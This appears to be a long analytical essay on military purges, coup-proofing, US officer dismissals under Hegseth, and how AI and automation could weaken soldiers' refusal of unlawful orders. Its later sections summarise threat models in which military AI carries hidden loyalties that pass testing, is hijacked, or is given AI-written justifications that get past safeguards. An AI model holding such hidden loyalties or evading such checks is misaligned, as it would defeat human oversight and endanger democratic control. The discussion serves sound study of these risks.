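Erdoğan and Gülen fell out in 2013. On July 15, 2016, officers tried to overthrow the government, and about 240 civilians died. The government blamed followers of Gülen, whose movement denies involvement. According to Eldem, the earlier trials seem to have opened up promotions for officers who later joined the coup attempt, and some former Sledgehammer defendants helped stop it.

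Any government would have had a lawful reason to arrest and dismiss the plotters of Turkey's 2016 coup attempt. The general staff counted 8,651 participants, or 1.5% of the armed forces, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Number of Turkish generals decreases 40 percent with post-coup attempt dismissals*. Al-Monitor (2016) reported that on July 27 the cabinet dismissed 1,684 military personnel by emergency decree and that they could not appeal. By early August the government had purged 44% of generals and admirals but only 3.4% of other officers, according to Defense News' *Turkey’s Failed Coup Leaves Military Weakened* (2016). That difference does not prove abuse, since Eldem reports that about 150 generals and admirals took part.

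The later dismissals are harder to justify. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s post-coup crackdown, 10 years on*, from an advocacy group run by Turkish exiles, puts the number expelled from the armed forces at 26,206, about three times the number who took part in the coup attempt. The government argued that it was removing a secret network, many of whose members had taken no part. Gurcan's *Tentative Transition* (2018) gives this some support, reporting that the chief of staff's aide told prosecutors he had recorded commanders' conversations for the network for years. But dismissing people by list, without individual hearings, was a poor way to tell secret members from innocent officers.

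The government also changed the structure of the armed forces, partly through decrees that bypassed parliament. It moved the gendarmerie, a rural police force with military weapons, and the coast guard from the general staff to the interior ministry, which then sought attack helicopters and armed drones. The president could now give orders directly to any commander without the chief of staff's approval. The defense ministry got the final say on all officers' promotions. The government also closed the military high schools and expelled about 16,000 cadets.

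Erdoğan's government has continued to exert political control over young officers. In August 2024, about 400 new graduates of the military academy chanted that they were soldiers of Mustafa Kemal, Turkey's secular founder. Erdoğan promised to purge those responsible, according to ABC News' *Turkish president vows to 'purge' military graduates who took a pro-secular oath*. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish defense ministry expels 8 military officers over secularist chant* reports that the defense ministry later dismissed five lieutenants and three of their commanders.

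All this may have made the officer corps obedient without making it loyal. In late 2017 Gurcan judged that most of the remaining generals were careerists who supported Erdoğan because he was powerful and who would change sides if power shifted. Such officers would probably help with a self-coup that looked likely to succeed and desert one that was failing. *The Turkish Armed Forces and Civil-military Relations in Turkey* (2019) concludes that the new presidential system strengthens civilian control of the military but not democratic control.

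### Venezuela under Chávez and Maduro

Hugo Chávez, a former lieutenant colonel who had led a failed coup in 1992, won Venezuela's presidency in 1998. The constitution adopted the next year gave the president control over senior military promotions, which had needed the legislature's approval. In April 2002 senior officers removed Chávez after a deadly protest, and the businessman who replaced him dissolved the legislature. Loyal troops restored Chávez within two days.

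Chávez then had a lawful reason to dismiss officers who had joined the coup, but he went much further. A 2008 law defined the armed forces as anti-imperialist, revolutionary and Bolivarian (Taş, *Marching to the populist drum?*). Bolivarian was also Chávez's name for his own political movement. He created a secret police force, which *The Shield & Sword of the State?* (Choulis, 2021) describes as a shield against internal threats, and a civilian militia that answered to the president.

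Nicolás Maduro, who succeeded Chávez in 2013, had never served as an officer and relied more on rewards. Taş writes that he promoted thousands of middle- and lower-ranking officers for personal loyalty. In 2019 the head of the US military's Southern Command estimated that Venezuela had about 2,000 generals, roughly twice as many as the much larger US armed forces. Having so many generals leaves each with fewer troops, so more of them would have to agree before they could resist an order together. In 2016 Maduro put his defense minister, a general, in charge of food distribution during severe shortages, which gave officers chances to profit.

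Venezuela's opposition won control of the legislature in 2015. Over the next two years the Supreme Court, packed with government allies, stripped the legislature of most of its powers, and Maduro set up a rival assembly. The high command supported him. In 2019 the legislature's leader, Juan Guaidó, claimed the presidency and promised amnesty to officers who changed sides. Hundreds of soldiers fled to Colombia, but few senior officers defected.

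Fear also kept officers obedient. Rafael Acosta, a navy officer accused of plotting, died in the custody of military counterintelligence in June 2019, about a week after his arrest. Because Maduro used rewards, surveillance and prosecution together, it is hard to tell which mattered most.

### Poland and Hungary

Poland's Law and Justice party won the 2015 election and made Antoni Macierewicz defense minister. Sierakowski (2017) called the reorganization that followed the most radical since the imposition of communist rule, and quoted a ministry statement that praised "wide-scale staffing changes". By the ministry's count, Macierewicz had replaced about 90% of the General Staff's leadership and 82% of the General Command's. He also created a Territorial Defense Force of part-time volunteers, which reported to him instead of the usual military commanders.

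In numbers alone, this turnover was greater than in Turkey. But many Polish officers resigned or moved to other posts, and the government did not jail hundreds of them or dismiss them by emergency decree. Other politicians also kept some control. President Andrzej Duda, from the same political camp, refused to approve new generals in August 2017 during a dispute with Macierewicz, and the prime minister replaced Macierewicz in January 2018. Law and Justice left office peacefully after the 2023 election. It never asked the army to help it stay in power, so it is unknown how the new commanders would have responded.

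In January 2023, Hungary's government issued a retirement decree that let it dismiss soldiers over 45 who had served for at least 25 years, and said it wanted a younger army. Such a rule covers most senior officers, so a minister can choose which of them to dismiss for political reasons while appearing to apply a neutral standard.

*Why Populists Love Dead Soldiers and Hate Live Officers* (Krebs 2026) includes Poland and Turkey among five countries where right-wing populist leaders celebrated the military but soon fell out with it. Such leaders lose nothing by praising fallen soldiers, but living officers may give them unwelcome advice.

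### The effects on coups and on fighting

Leaders who build rival security forces seem to make coups less likely to succeed, but no less likely to be attempted. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) compared countries' security forces over time and examined sixteen cases. It found that rival forces lowered the success rate mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup, and that creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

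A rival force can itself become a threat, as it did in Syria. In early 1984, while Asad was recovering from an illness, his brother Rifaat challenged him with the four brigades of the Defense Companies, the first of Syria's parallel armies. Asad needed two other special forces and part of an armored division to make them back down.

Purges appear to protect leaders for a time. Sudduth reports that a purge within the past three years makes a successful attempt to remove an authoritarian leader nearly 13% less likely. But Sudduth also finds that leaders tend to purge top officers when the army is already too weak to strike back, so some of the apparent benefit may come from that weakness. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that such measures give rulers more time but leave the underlying risk of a coup high.

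Surveillance has a better record, at least in autocracies, where Choulis finds that secret police make coup attempts less likely. The effect of government spending seems to depend on rank. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that senior and junior officers have different incentives. In the Middle East and North Africa, military spending helped deter coups by senior officers, while junior officers were less likely to attempt them where governments spent more on social programs.

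These measures usually make armies worse at fighting. Leaders remove experienced commanders, the remaining officers report what the leader wants to hear, and frequent transfers keep units from learning to work together. In Iraq, once Saddam Hussein feared losing the war with Iran, he began promoting officers on merit and letting commanders train and talk to one another, and the army's performance improved rapidly in 1987 and 1988. In Turkey, Gurcan reports that the purge cut the number of pilots per warplane from nearly two to 0.8.

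*Military purges and the recurrence of civil conflict* (2016) found that dictators who purged senior officers after a civil war were less likely to face another. Purges also weaken a military's ability to fight, which gives leaders at war a reason to hold back, but an elected leader with no serious foreign enemy may be willing to accept that loss.

Almost all of this research measures coups, and much of it covers only dictatorships, so it does not show how much the same tools reduce military refusal in a democracy. The effect on refusal could be larger, because a few cautious officers can still start a coup but may never be the first to refuse an order.

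### Telling a loyalty purge from an ordinary change of command

Elected civilians are entitled to choose their generals. In 1987 Turkey's prime minister, Turgut Özal, passed over the military's preferred candidate for chief of staff and appointed Necip Torumtay. Torumtay was evidently not blindly loyal to Özal, since he resigned three years later over Özal's handling of the Gulf crisis.

A leader's stated reasons are weak evidence by themselves. *Purging militaries* (Sudduth, 2020), which presents a dataset of 1,007 purges in dictatorships, notes that rulers can always accuse officers of crimes or incompetence. Observers can learn more by checking whether the reason fits the people dismissed and whether the leader overlooks the same fault in allies. According to Fair Observer, Macierewicz acted as if communist-era appointees filled Poland's army, although the previous center-right government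 had chosen many of its leaders. A colonel who was 50 in 2016 had been only about 23 when communist rule ended.

After a real coup attempt, the number of dismissals matters less than whether each officer can see the evidence against them and appeal. Turkey's first decree did not meet that standard, though many of the people it listed may have been guilty.

When the legislature must consent to appointments, a leader has to justify them to people outside the executive. Removing that requirement, as Venezuela's 1999 constitution did, or getting around it with emergency decrees is grounds for suspicion. But consent is a weak check if the leader's party controls the legislature and approves everyone. Duda's refusal in Poland was stronger evidence of a working check because he and the minister belonged to the same political camp.

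The choice of replacements is often the best evidence of whether a government wants more capable commanders or more loyal ones. A government that wants better commanders will usually pick officers with relevant experience, including some with no ties to it. Personal connections, sudden promotions over many more senior officers, and changes to the qualifications for a post suggest that it is choosing for loyalty. After the 2016 coup attempt, Turkey dropped the rule that its chief of staff must first have commanded the army, navy or air force, so the president could choose any remaining four-star officer.

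A leader who wants a new strategy or better results in battle has little reason to remove legal advisers. Removing them along with the generals suggests the leader expects legal objections. Days after Hegseth dismissed two of the services' top lawyers, Cohn (2025) warned in *Trump's Military Purge Spells Trouble for Democracy and Defense* that firing officers for perceived disloyalty is often part of a strategy to consolidate power. Changes to military courts are harder to interpret. Turkey abolished its separate military judiciary after 2016, but those courts had long shielded officers from civilian judges.

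A patient leader could pass all of these tests. Generals usually spend only a few years at each rank, so a government that wins three or four elections can choose nearly all the generals without dismissing anyone.

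## Dismissals and pressure on US officers since 2025

Within days of returning to office, President Trump began dismissing senior officers before their terms ended, starting with the head of the Coast Guard. By the end of September 2026, he and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had fired more than two dozen military leaders or pushed them to retire, according to *Hegseth confirms cuts in State of the military forces address* (Toropin, Finley and Kinnard, 2026). The law lets a president remove officers from these posts, so the dispute is mostly about motives. The administration says it is shrinking a bloated high command and promoting on merit, while critics fear it is choosing officers for loyalty.

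### The removals

This table of the most prominent departures draws mainly on *Hegseth fires top military planner* (Cook, 2026) and *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* (Scribner, 2026).

| Date | Person and post | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | General Charles Q. Brown Jr., chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Hegseth called him "not the right man for the moment" |
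| February 2025 | Admiral Lisa Franchetti, head of the navy | No individual reason |
| February 2025 | General James Slife, vice chief of the air force | No individual reason |
| February 2025 | Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer, top lawyers of the army and the air force | Hegseth had called military lawyers "roadblocks" |
| August 2025 | General David Allvin, head of the air force | Announced his retirement halfway through his term |
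| October 2025 | Admiral Alvin Holsey, head of Southern Command | No reason |
| April 2026 | General Randy George, head of the army | An official said it was time for new leadership |
| August 2026 | Dan Driscoll, army secretary (a civilian) | Resigned after reported friction with Hegseth |
| October 2026 | Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, top planner on the Joint Staff | Officials accused him of leaking |

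Holsey's command was carrying out strikes on alleged drug boats. The strikes had begun weeks before Hegseth announced Holsey's exit. News reports at the time said that Holsey had raised concerns about them, but neither he nor Hegseth gave that as the reason for his exit. He left about a year into what is usually a three-year post. The strikes continued, and by September 2026 they had killed more than 200 people.

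George lost his post nearly five weeks into the war with Iran, and the Pentagon gave no reason (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His removal angered members of both parties in Congress. Sylvia, the top military planner on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was fired and accused of leaking classified information (Stewart, 2026). A defense official said he was under investigation for giving information to the press (Slayton and Nieberg, 2026). If Sylvia did leak secrets, any president would be justified in dismissing him. His predecessor had also left early, after reportedly clashing with Hegseth for months.

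On September 30, 2025, Hegseth gathered hundreds of generals and admirals at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. The scale of the meeting had no recent precedent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inside the Room for Trump and Hegseth’s Speeches to Top Military Brass*. Hegseth said that officers who disagreed with the administration's direction should resign, and Trump suggested using dangerous American cities as military training grounds. The officers stayed almost completely silent.

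Hegseth advised officers to resign if they disagreed with the general direction of policy. This resembles the view that officers should leave if they cannot in conscience carry out a policy, but those who defend that view reserve resignation for grave cases. If officers followed Hegseth's advice, the president would hear fewer warnings before giving an order.

### Firings and abolished posts

Hegseth returned to Quantico a year later to address junior officers and enlisted leaders. He said the Pentagon had eliminated roughly one in five generals and admirals through firings or position cuts, according to CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department"* (2026). Other accounts of the speech describe the cut as unfinished. WNYC's *Leaning into culture war flashpoints, Hegseth says he has transformed U.S. military* (2026) reports that he claimed a 10% reduction so far and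 a goal of 20%, and Toropin and colleagues give January 1, 2027, as the deadline. The full cut would remove about 170 active-duty generals and admirals and leave around 680, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon to cut 20% of general and admiral positions by Jan. 1* (2026).

Firings account for little of the reduction in the high command. The two dozen officers fired are about 3% of 850, and firing a general does not shrink the high command if someone else takes the post. But the firings reached the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Of the eight members in office when Trump returned, at least four left before their terms ended.

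Abolishing posts can also be a way to remove particular officers, because someone has to choose which posts to cut. The administration can do this without a new law, by leaving a post empty and not sending the Senate a nominee. Still, shrinking the high command is not in itself a form of coup-proofing. Maduro enlarged Venezuela's, and a smaller American high command can leave a general in charge of more troops, and so able to withhold more of them.

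### The administration's case

The argument that the force is top-heavy has some merit. When Hegseth ordered the first cuts in May 2025, he noted that the United States had 17 four- and five-star generals for 12 million troops in the Second World War, and 44 four-star officers for 2.1 million now, according to Axios' *Hegseth orders 20% cut to top military ranks* (2025). That is one for every 700,000 troops then and one for every 48,000 now. There are fewer generals and admirals in total than there were from the 1960s to the 1980s, but they make up a larger share of the force, Defense One (2025) reported. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that the military should have no more generals and admirals than it needs, but that Hegseth's half-page memo lacked detail. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, saw possible merit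 in the 2026 cut but wanted to see the reasoning first.

A president's right to choose commanders is the better explanation for why Trump replaced Brown and George. A top-heavy force does not explain it, since their posts still exist. President Biden had nominated Brown, Franchetti and Slife, and a president elected to change defense policy can reasonably want officers who believe in the change. In his 2026 speech, Hegseth said that generals who seemed to think civilian control was "simply a suggestion" no longer worked there, according to Portside's *Hegseth Confirms Plan To Cut 20% of US Top Military Brass* (2026). Milley's vow to "fight from the inside" gives that complaint some basis, but Milley had retired more than a year before Hegseth took office.

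Hegseth also argues that his predecessors politicized promotions by favoring women and minorities, and he calls the new force "color-blind". After the first Quantico meeting, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, praised the administration for "removing politics", Defense One reported. In 2022 Brown, then head of the Air Force, co-signed a memo setting goals for the racial makeup of officer applicants, but it did not cover generals. Vice Admiral Nancy Lacore, whom Hegseth fired as head of the Navy Reserve in August 2025, sat on dozens of promotion boards and said she had never seen one promote officers by race or gender quota (Yemi, 2026, *Trump official humiliated by Navy chief he fired in brutal takedown*).

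### The critics' case

Critics reply that the administration has introduced a political test of its own. Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Defense Department official (not the scholar Risa Brooks), wrote in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (2025) that Trump had replaced the officers dismissed in his first two months with people he considered more loyal to his agenda. She thought the message to everyone else was that displeasing the president would quickly end a career. Lacore, who won a House seat in November 2026, said some of the replacements were "politically motivated". A Pentagon spokesman accused her of making false claims while supporting an "overtly political" effort to impeach Hegseth.

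The reports about lower-ranking officers are more worrying. Hegseth stopped four army officers, including two Black officers and two women, from becoming one-star generals, according to Michigan Public's *Defense Secretary Hegseth intervened to stop promotions of Black and female officers* (2026). In November 2026, Senate Democrats demanded to know why the Pentagon had told staff to search the internet for the political histories of officers already chosen for promotion, according to *Hegseth's mysterious internet searches spark Senate demand for answers* (2026) on the left-leaning news site Raw Story. Such decisions could affect the military for longer than the firings, because the next decade's top commanders will come from today's new generals.

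Ending officers' careers because of their race, sex or support for diversity programs would be unjust, but it would not necessarily make the military more willing to help a president break the law. Screening officers for their political past carries a greater risk of that, because it could fill the senior ranks with one party's supporters.

### Signs of a loyalty purge

The removal of the two top military lawyers is the clearest warning sign under the tests for telling a loyalty purge from an ordinary change of command. Hegseth's long-standing complaint that military lawyers put needless limits on soldiers in combat offers a more innocent explanation, but they also advise on whether troops may act against Americans at home.

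The administration also seems to treat its allies more leniently. In March 2025, Hegseth sent the timing of imminent air strikes in Yemen to a group chat that included a journalist, and he kept his post. The comparison with Sylvia is imperfect, because a defense secretary can declassify information and the journalist was in the chat by mistake.

The choice of replacements gives mixed evidence. Trump brought General Dan Caine out of retirement to succeed Brown as chairman, and waived the usual legal requirement that a chairman has already held one of the military's top posts. General Christopher LaNeve was Hegseth's senior military assistant before Trump nominated him as the army's second-ranking officer, and he became the army's acting head after George left. Both men were promoted quickly, but both were experienced. Caine had been the CIA's associate director for military affairs, and LaNeve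 had commanded the 82nd Airborne Division.

Other signs of a purge are missing. The Senate still has the power to confirm senior officers, which Venezuela's legislature lost under the 1999 constitution, and it confirmed Caine. Turkey jailed officers it dismissed, but the Trump administration has not, and Lacore, one of the officers it dismissed, was free to run for office against the president's party.

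The administration has so far explained too few of the removals for anyone to judge whether loyalty decided most of them. A list of who loses a post in the 20% cut would be better evidence, as would proof of whether the internet searches changed any promotion.

### How serving officers have reacted

Evidence about serving officers is mostly anecdotal. Some former officers say Hegseth forced them to retire after they questioned decisions, according to Raw Story's *Ousted heroes sound alarm over 'intimidated' Hegseth* (2026). Military leaders also criticized the first Quantico speech to The Washington Times, a conservative newspaper, according to National Memo's *Military Leaders Deliver Scorching Rebuke Of Hegseth In Far-Right Newspaper* (2025). Hegseth dismisses reports of low morale and cites record retention, but retention figures for the whole force don't measure whether generals still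 speak frankly. Early retirements are also hard to interpret, because an officer may leave in protest, under pressure or for a better-paid job.

Unexplained dismissals could deter officers from objecting more than explained ones. Officers who don't know why a colleague was fired may avoid disagreeing about anything, whereas if they knew the exact reason, they could avoid doing the same thing and still object to an illegal plan. The firings have not stopped all objections. General Sherman objected to the MacArthur Park operation in 2025, months after Trump dismissed Brown.

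### What Congress can do

The Senate must confirm promotions to general and admiral. A board of officers first recommends names, and the president can remove a name before the Senate votes. Senators can reject or delay a nominee, but they cannot restore a removed name or reinstate an officer whom the president has fired. Congress can also draw officers into partisan disputes. The Senate usually approves officers in large groups without objection, so one senator can cause long delays by objecting. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville, a Republican, held up more than 400 promotions for months over the Pentagon's abortion policy.

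*Democrats ask Hegseth for details about officer removals* (Parks, 2026) reports that Democratic senators asked Hegseth in July 2026 to explain why he had blocked several promotions. As the minority party, they could do little if he refused. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, when their committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee and a critic of the unexplained dismissals, is the likely next chairman. Mark Kelly is in line to lead one of its subcommittees. He knows the subject well, but Republicans may call his questions a personal feud because he is suing Hegseth over the attempt to cut Kelly's pension.

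A Democratic Senate could refuse to confirm replacements it considers partisan, though Hegseth could respond by leaving posts empty or using acting commanders. Congress could also require written reasons for each dismissal and each blocked promotion. It would probably do this through the annual defense bill, which is hard for a president to stop. Congress overrode Trump's 2020 veto of that bill. Impeaching Hegseth would be less promising, because a House majority can impeach but removal takes two-thirds of the Senate.

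### Whether a president could do without the military

The loyalty of officers matters less if a president can coerce people without them. Rosa Brooks argues that the US military is no longer the "sole or even primary coercive threat" to democracy. The framers of the Constitution divided authority over the armed forces because, in 1787, organized militaries had a near-monopoly on large-scale force. She writes that many others can now coerce people on a similar scale, including civilian agencies, hackers, users of AI-generated disinformation and very rich individuals. Elon Musk, for example, owns a satellite network that the US military depends on.

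Rosa Brooks concludes that healthy civil-military relations are no longer enough to protect democracy, though she accepts that the misuse of troops at home remains a serious danger. Her most striking example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump created in January 2025 and put Musk in charge of. A small team took control of payroll, personnel and data systems across the government. Within weeks, it had helped put thousands of employees on leave and freeze billions of dollars. Officials who had resisted Trump in his first term quickly complied, and universities and charities lost the money they needed to pay staff.

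Her reasoning suggests that a president could use federal law enforcement in place of soldiers, though she does not argue this herself. The Department of Homeland Security said in January 2026 that its main immigration enforcement agency had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000 in about a year. The Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to these officers and agents, and a president can send them into a city without federalizing the Guard or invoking the Insurrection Act. That January, the immigration operation in Minneapolis went ahead while the soldiers on standby stayed in Alaska.

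Federal agents could not replace the military everywhere. The active-duty force has about 1.3 million members, and 22,000 agents are too few to control several large cities at once. The administration itself told courts in 2025 that it needed the National Guard because protesters were hampering immigration agents. Agents also swear to defend the Constitution, and courts can order them to stop. DOGE's methods are limited too, because they work best on people who depend on federal jobs or money. Cutting off legislators' pay, for example, would not keep them out of the chamber.

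But closing a legislature for one night takes far fewer people than controlling a country. In Seoul, about 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances to the National Assembly. A president who used federal agents in this way would only need the army to stay in its barracks. Military officers could refuse every unlawful order they received and still not prevent the self-coup. To stop it, they would have to use force against the government's own agents, which would come much closer to a military coup.

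## What automation would do to military refusal

A leader could replace reluctant soldiers with federal agents or machines. Automating part of an operation leaves fewer people to persuade, but how many fewer depends on the kind of machine. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Stop Saying "AI"*, arguing that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another.

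A decision-support system sorts intelligence, suggests targets or compares plans, and leaves people to decide and act. In remote operation, a crew controls a drone or vehicle from a distance. An autonomous weapon, once someone has launched it, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Each leaves different people able to stop an order:

| Where an order can stop | Decision support | Remote operation | Autonomous weapons |
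|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Lawyers have less time for each decision | Little change | Lawyers can review the weapon's rules in advance, but not each attack |
| Staff planning | A few people do the work of many | Little change | A few people set the mission |
| Field command | Commanders still approve, but faster | Commanders still approve, often from far away | One commander may be enough to launch many weapons |
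| The soldier on the spot | Still there | A crew watching a screen | Nobody |
| Leaks and delays | Fewer planners know | Crews and technicians may know | Mostly technicians and programmers may know |

Real systems can mix these types. Wood and colleagues discuss weapons that use AI to finish an attack after losing contact with their operators. If a crew refused an order by cutting the link to such a weapon, that might not stop the attack.

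### Maven and the war with Iran

The US military's main decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the system puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. AI models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. A user can select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Human analysts are still responsible for checking the AI's labels.

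Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. CSIS calls that a tenfold increase over what was possible before. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month.

Much of the saving in people comes from staff planning. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that an army corps using Maven in exercises matched the performance of the best targeting cell of the Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell. Exercises are easier than wars, but the software has improved since then. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving information between them. Any of those people might have asked what a plan was for, slowed it down or told a journalist.

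Maven can also limit what users see according to their role and clearance. This protects secrets, but it would help the planners of a self-coup hide a task's purpose from the people performing it.

Commanders still approve strikes, but they have less time to think. According to Probasco, army leaders hope that units using Maven will make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per target, hardly enough time to consult a lawyer. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets is "exceedingly small".

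On the first day of the war, a US strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its findings, and accounts of AI's role differ. O'Connor cites reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the military missed the note. Officers who approve a target from an outdated file have no reason to refuse unless they notice that it is outdated, and they are less likely to notice if they have only a minute to look.

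Legal review is harder to automate, because someone has to take responsibility for the advice. But Maven already includes a language-model-powered policy library for the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. A similar tool could help an honest officer find the law quickly. It could also give a leader a plausible legal argument within minutes after human lawyers declined to write one.

Passive resistance would become riskier too, because software can record when each request arrived and who acted on it. The same records could later help prosecutors prove who carried out an unlawful order, which would give officers some reason to hesitate before obeying one.

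### Whether fewer people means fewer refusals

Suppose an operation needs n people, and each independently refuses with probability 0.1. The chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

This is practically 100% for 2,000 people, about 88% for 20, and about 27% for three. On these assumptions, cutting a staff from 2,000 to 20 matters much less than cutting it from 20 to three.

The calculation exaggerates the protection a large staff provides, because people do not refuse independently. They hear the same legal arguments and watch what their colleagues do. Suppose half of all orders look lawful enough that nobody refuses, and each person refuses the other half with probability 0.2. Each person's average probability of refusing is still 0.1, but the chance of at least one refusal falls to about 49% for 20 people and 24% for three. If everyone always makes the same choice, the chance is 10%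 regardless of staff size.

A leader can also replace people who refuse. If each post has one substitute, and the original holder and the substitute each refuse with probability 0.1, both will refuse 1% of the time. The chance that both refuse in at least one post is about 18% with 20 posts and 3% with three. A leader who needs only three people can also pick the most loyal ones, whose chance of refusing may be well below 0.1.

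A planner who warns the legislature or a newspaper, however, may achieve more than one who steps aside, because replacing the planner does not undo the leak. Automation could therefore do the most damage by making secrets easier to keep. Yoon's drone flights over Pyongyang, meant to create a pretext for martial law, already needed far fewer people than martial law itself.

### Armed forces loyal to one leader

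Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in 2025. The paper argues that even dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance limits what a ruler can do. It argues that AI systems could replace almost all of those people and be loyal to a single person.

An elected leader might acquire such a force without planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival country leads the military to buy robots that replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the rush to deploy them leaves little time for objections. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order.

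Forethought also describes more secretive methods. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into military AI systems, which might pass every test and still obey the developer later. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could seize control of the machines. A small group could use AI to design and build its own weapons in secret. These methods would suit a company executive better than a president, who can demand obedience openly.

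The leader would need to automate only part of the army. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. Machines might make this easier. If officers join the side they expect to win, as in Singh's theory of military coups, a force that is certain to obey gives the leader an early advantage, and no rival commander can persuade it to change sides. As with federal agents, human units could stop the automated force only by fighting it.

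Forethought wrote in April 2025 that this would require AI far beyond what existed then. The systems would have to surpass top human experts at tasks such as weapons development and strategic planning, and control robots that could fully replace soldiers. AI has advanced quickly since, but more visibly in software and reasoning than in robots that can do an infantry soldier's job.

### What machines still need people to do

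Closing a legislature by force means controlling a building and the streets around it. Public accounts of the Iran war describe AI being used to find targets and plan strikes, not robots occupying ground. Ground robots are improving. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, after the soldiers there surrendered. But threatening a trench with explosives is much simpler than searching a parliament, telling lawmakers from staff and removing people without killing them. No army is publicly known to have robots that can do all this.

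A leader might still use armed drones to keep lawmakers away from the legislature. Soldiers in Seoul held back when civilians got in their way, but an autonomous drone would hold back only if someone had programmed it to. If the threat failed, the leader would have to choose between giving up and killing people in public, and a massacre could turn officials and human army units against the leader.

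A remotely operated aircraft still has a crew who can refuse to fly or fire. They are in no physical danger, so they have less reason than frightened soldiers to shoot in self-defense. But distance may make it easier to obey an order to kill, and a camera does not show why a crowd has gathered. There seems to be no good public evidence on whether remote crews refuse more or less often than soldiers on the ground.

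Even autonomous machines need people to arm, repair and recharge them. Small electric drones often fly for less than an hour, so technicians who walked out could ground them within hours, unless charging stations recharged them automatically. Larger vehicles could run for longer. The technicians also might not learn what the machines were doing until the operation was over.

### Machines that reject unlawful orders

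Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, start from the My Lai massacre, where Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed to protect villagers and told his crew to shoot any American soldiers who fired on them. Probasco and Jang imagine a drone in his place, which they said was not possible at the time. As a "coach", the drone would warn soldiers that they were attacking civilians, but the soldiers could ignore it. As an "enforcer", it would force them to stop, if necessary by threatening to shoot.

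Giving a government drones that can force its own soldiers to comply would be dangerous, because a leader could reprogram them to punish refusal. A machine that just declines to carry out an unlawful order would be safer. Forethought wants autonomous military systems to refuse some orders even when a commander insists they are legal.

Machines programmed to refuse certain orders would have an advantage over people, because copies of the same program would mostly respond the same way to the same order. A leader could not easily get around a refusal by finding a more willing copy. But if the rule for refusing is badly written, or the leader has it changed, it fails in every machine at once. A software update might change the rule overnight, much faster than the years it takes to remake an officer corps.

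A rule could work for manifestly unlawful orders, such as one to fire on peaceful protesters, if the machine could recognize the situation. It would work much less well when the law is disputed. In the Los Angeles case, a robot programmed to follow the latest court ruling would have stood down in June 2025 and returned to duty within hours. One programmed to apply the statute directly would have needed a definition of "rebellion" that the courts had not yet settled.

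Developers would have to decide what the machine does when it is unclear whether an order is lawful. If it defers to the president, it offers little protection against a self-coup, because a president's lawyers can usually create some doubt. Forethought adds that leaders could use AI to write justifications that get past the safeguards. If the machine refuses whenever there is doubt, it will also block lawful orders, and its programmers will have a veto over an elected government, much like the one Turkey's guardian officers claimed.

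Some people think machines should not make these decisions at all. Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?* cites the International Committee of the Red Cross, which holds that machines cannot make the legal judgments that the laws of armed conflict require. If so, a machine is even less suited to settling a constitutional dispute.

A short list of forbidden acts would be more practical. Developers could, for example, make armed robots unable to enter a parliament unless the legislature admits them with a code the president does not have. The exception matters because a legislature may need troops, as Congress did at the Capitol on January 6, 2021. This would work only if the president could not alter the software.

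Forethought also recommends safeguards that do not depend on a machine's legal judgment. Governments could have independent experts check military AI for hidden loyalties, buy it from several companies, and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies that supply military AI can also refuse to cooperate, which could have a similar effect to refusal by soldiers or officers if the armed forces depended on one supplier. Google, an early partner in the Maven project, withdrew in 2018. Democracy Now! reports that more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a letter opposing the work. Palantir took over, and the project continued.

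Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and its model, Claude, supplied Maven's language functions. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

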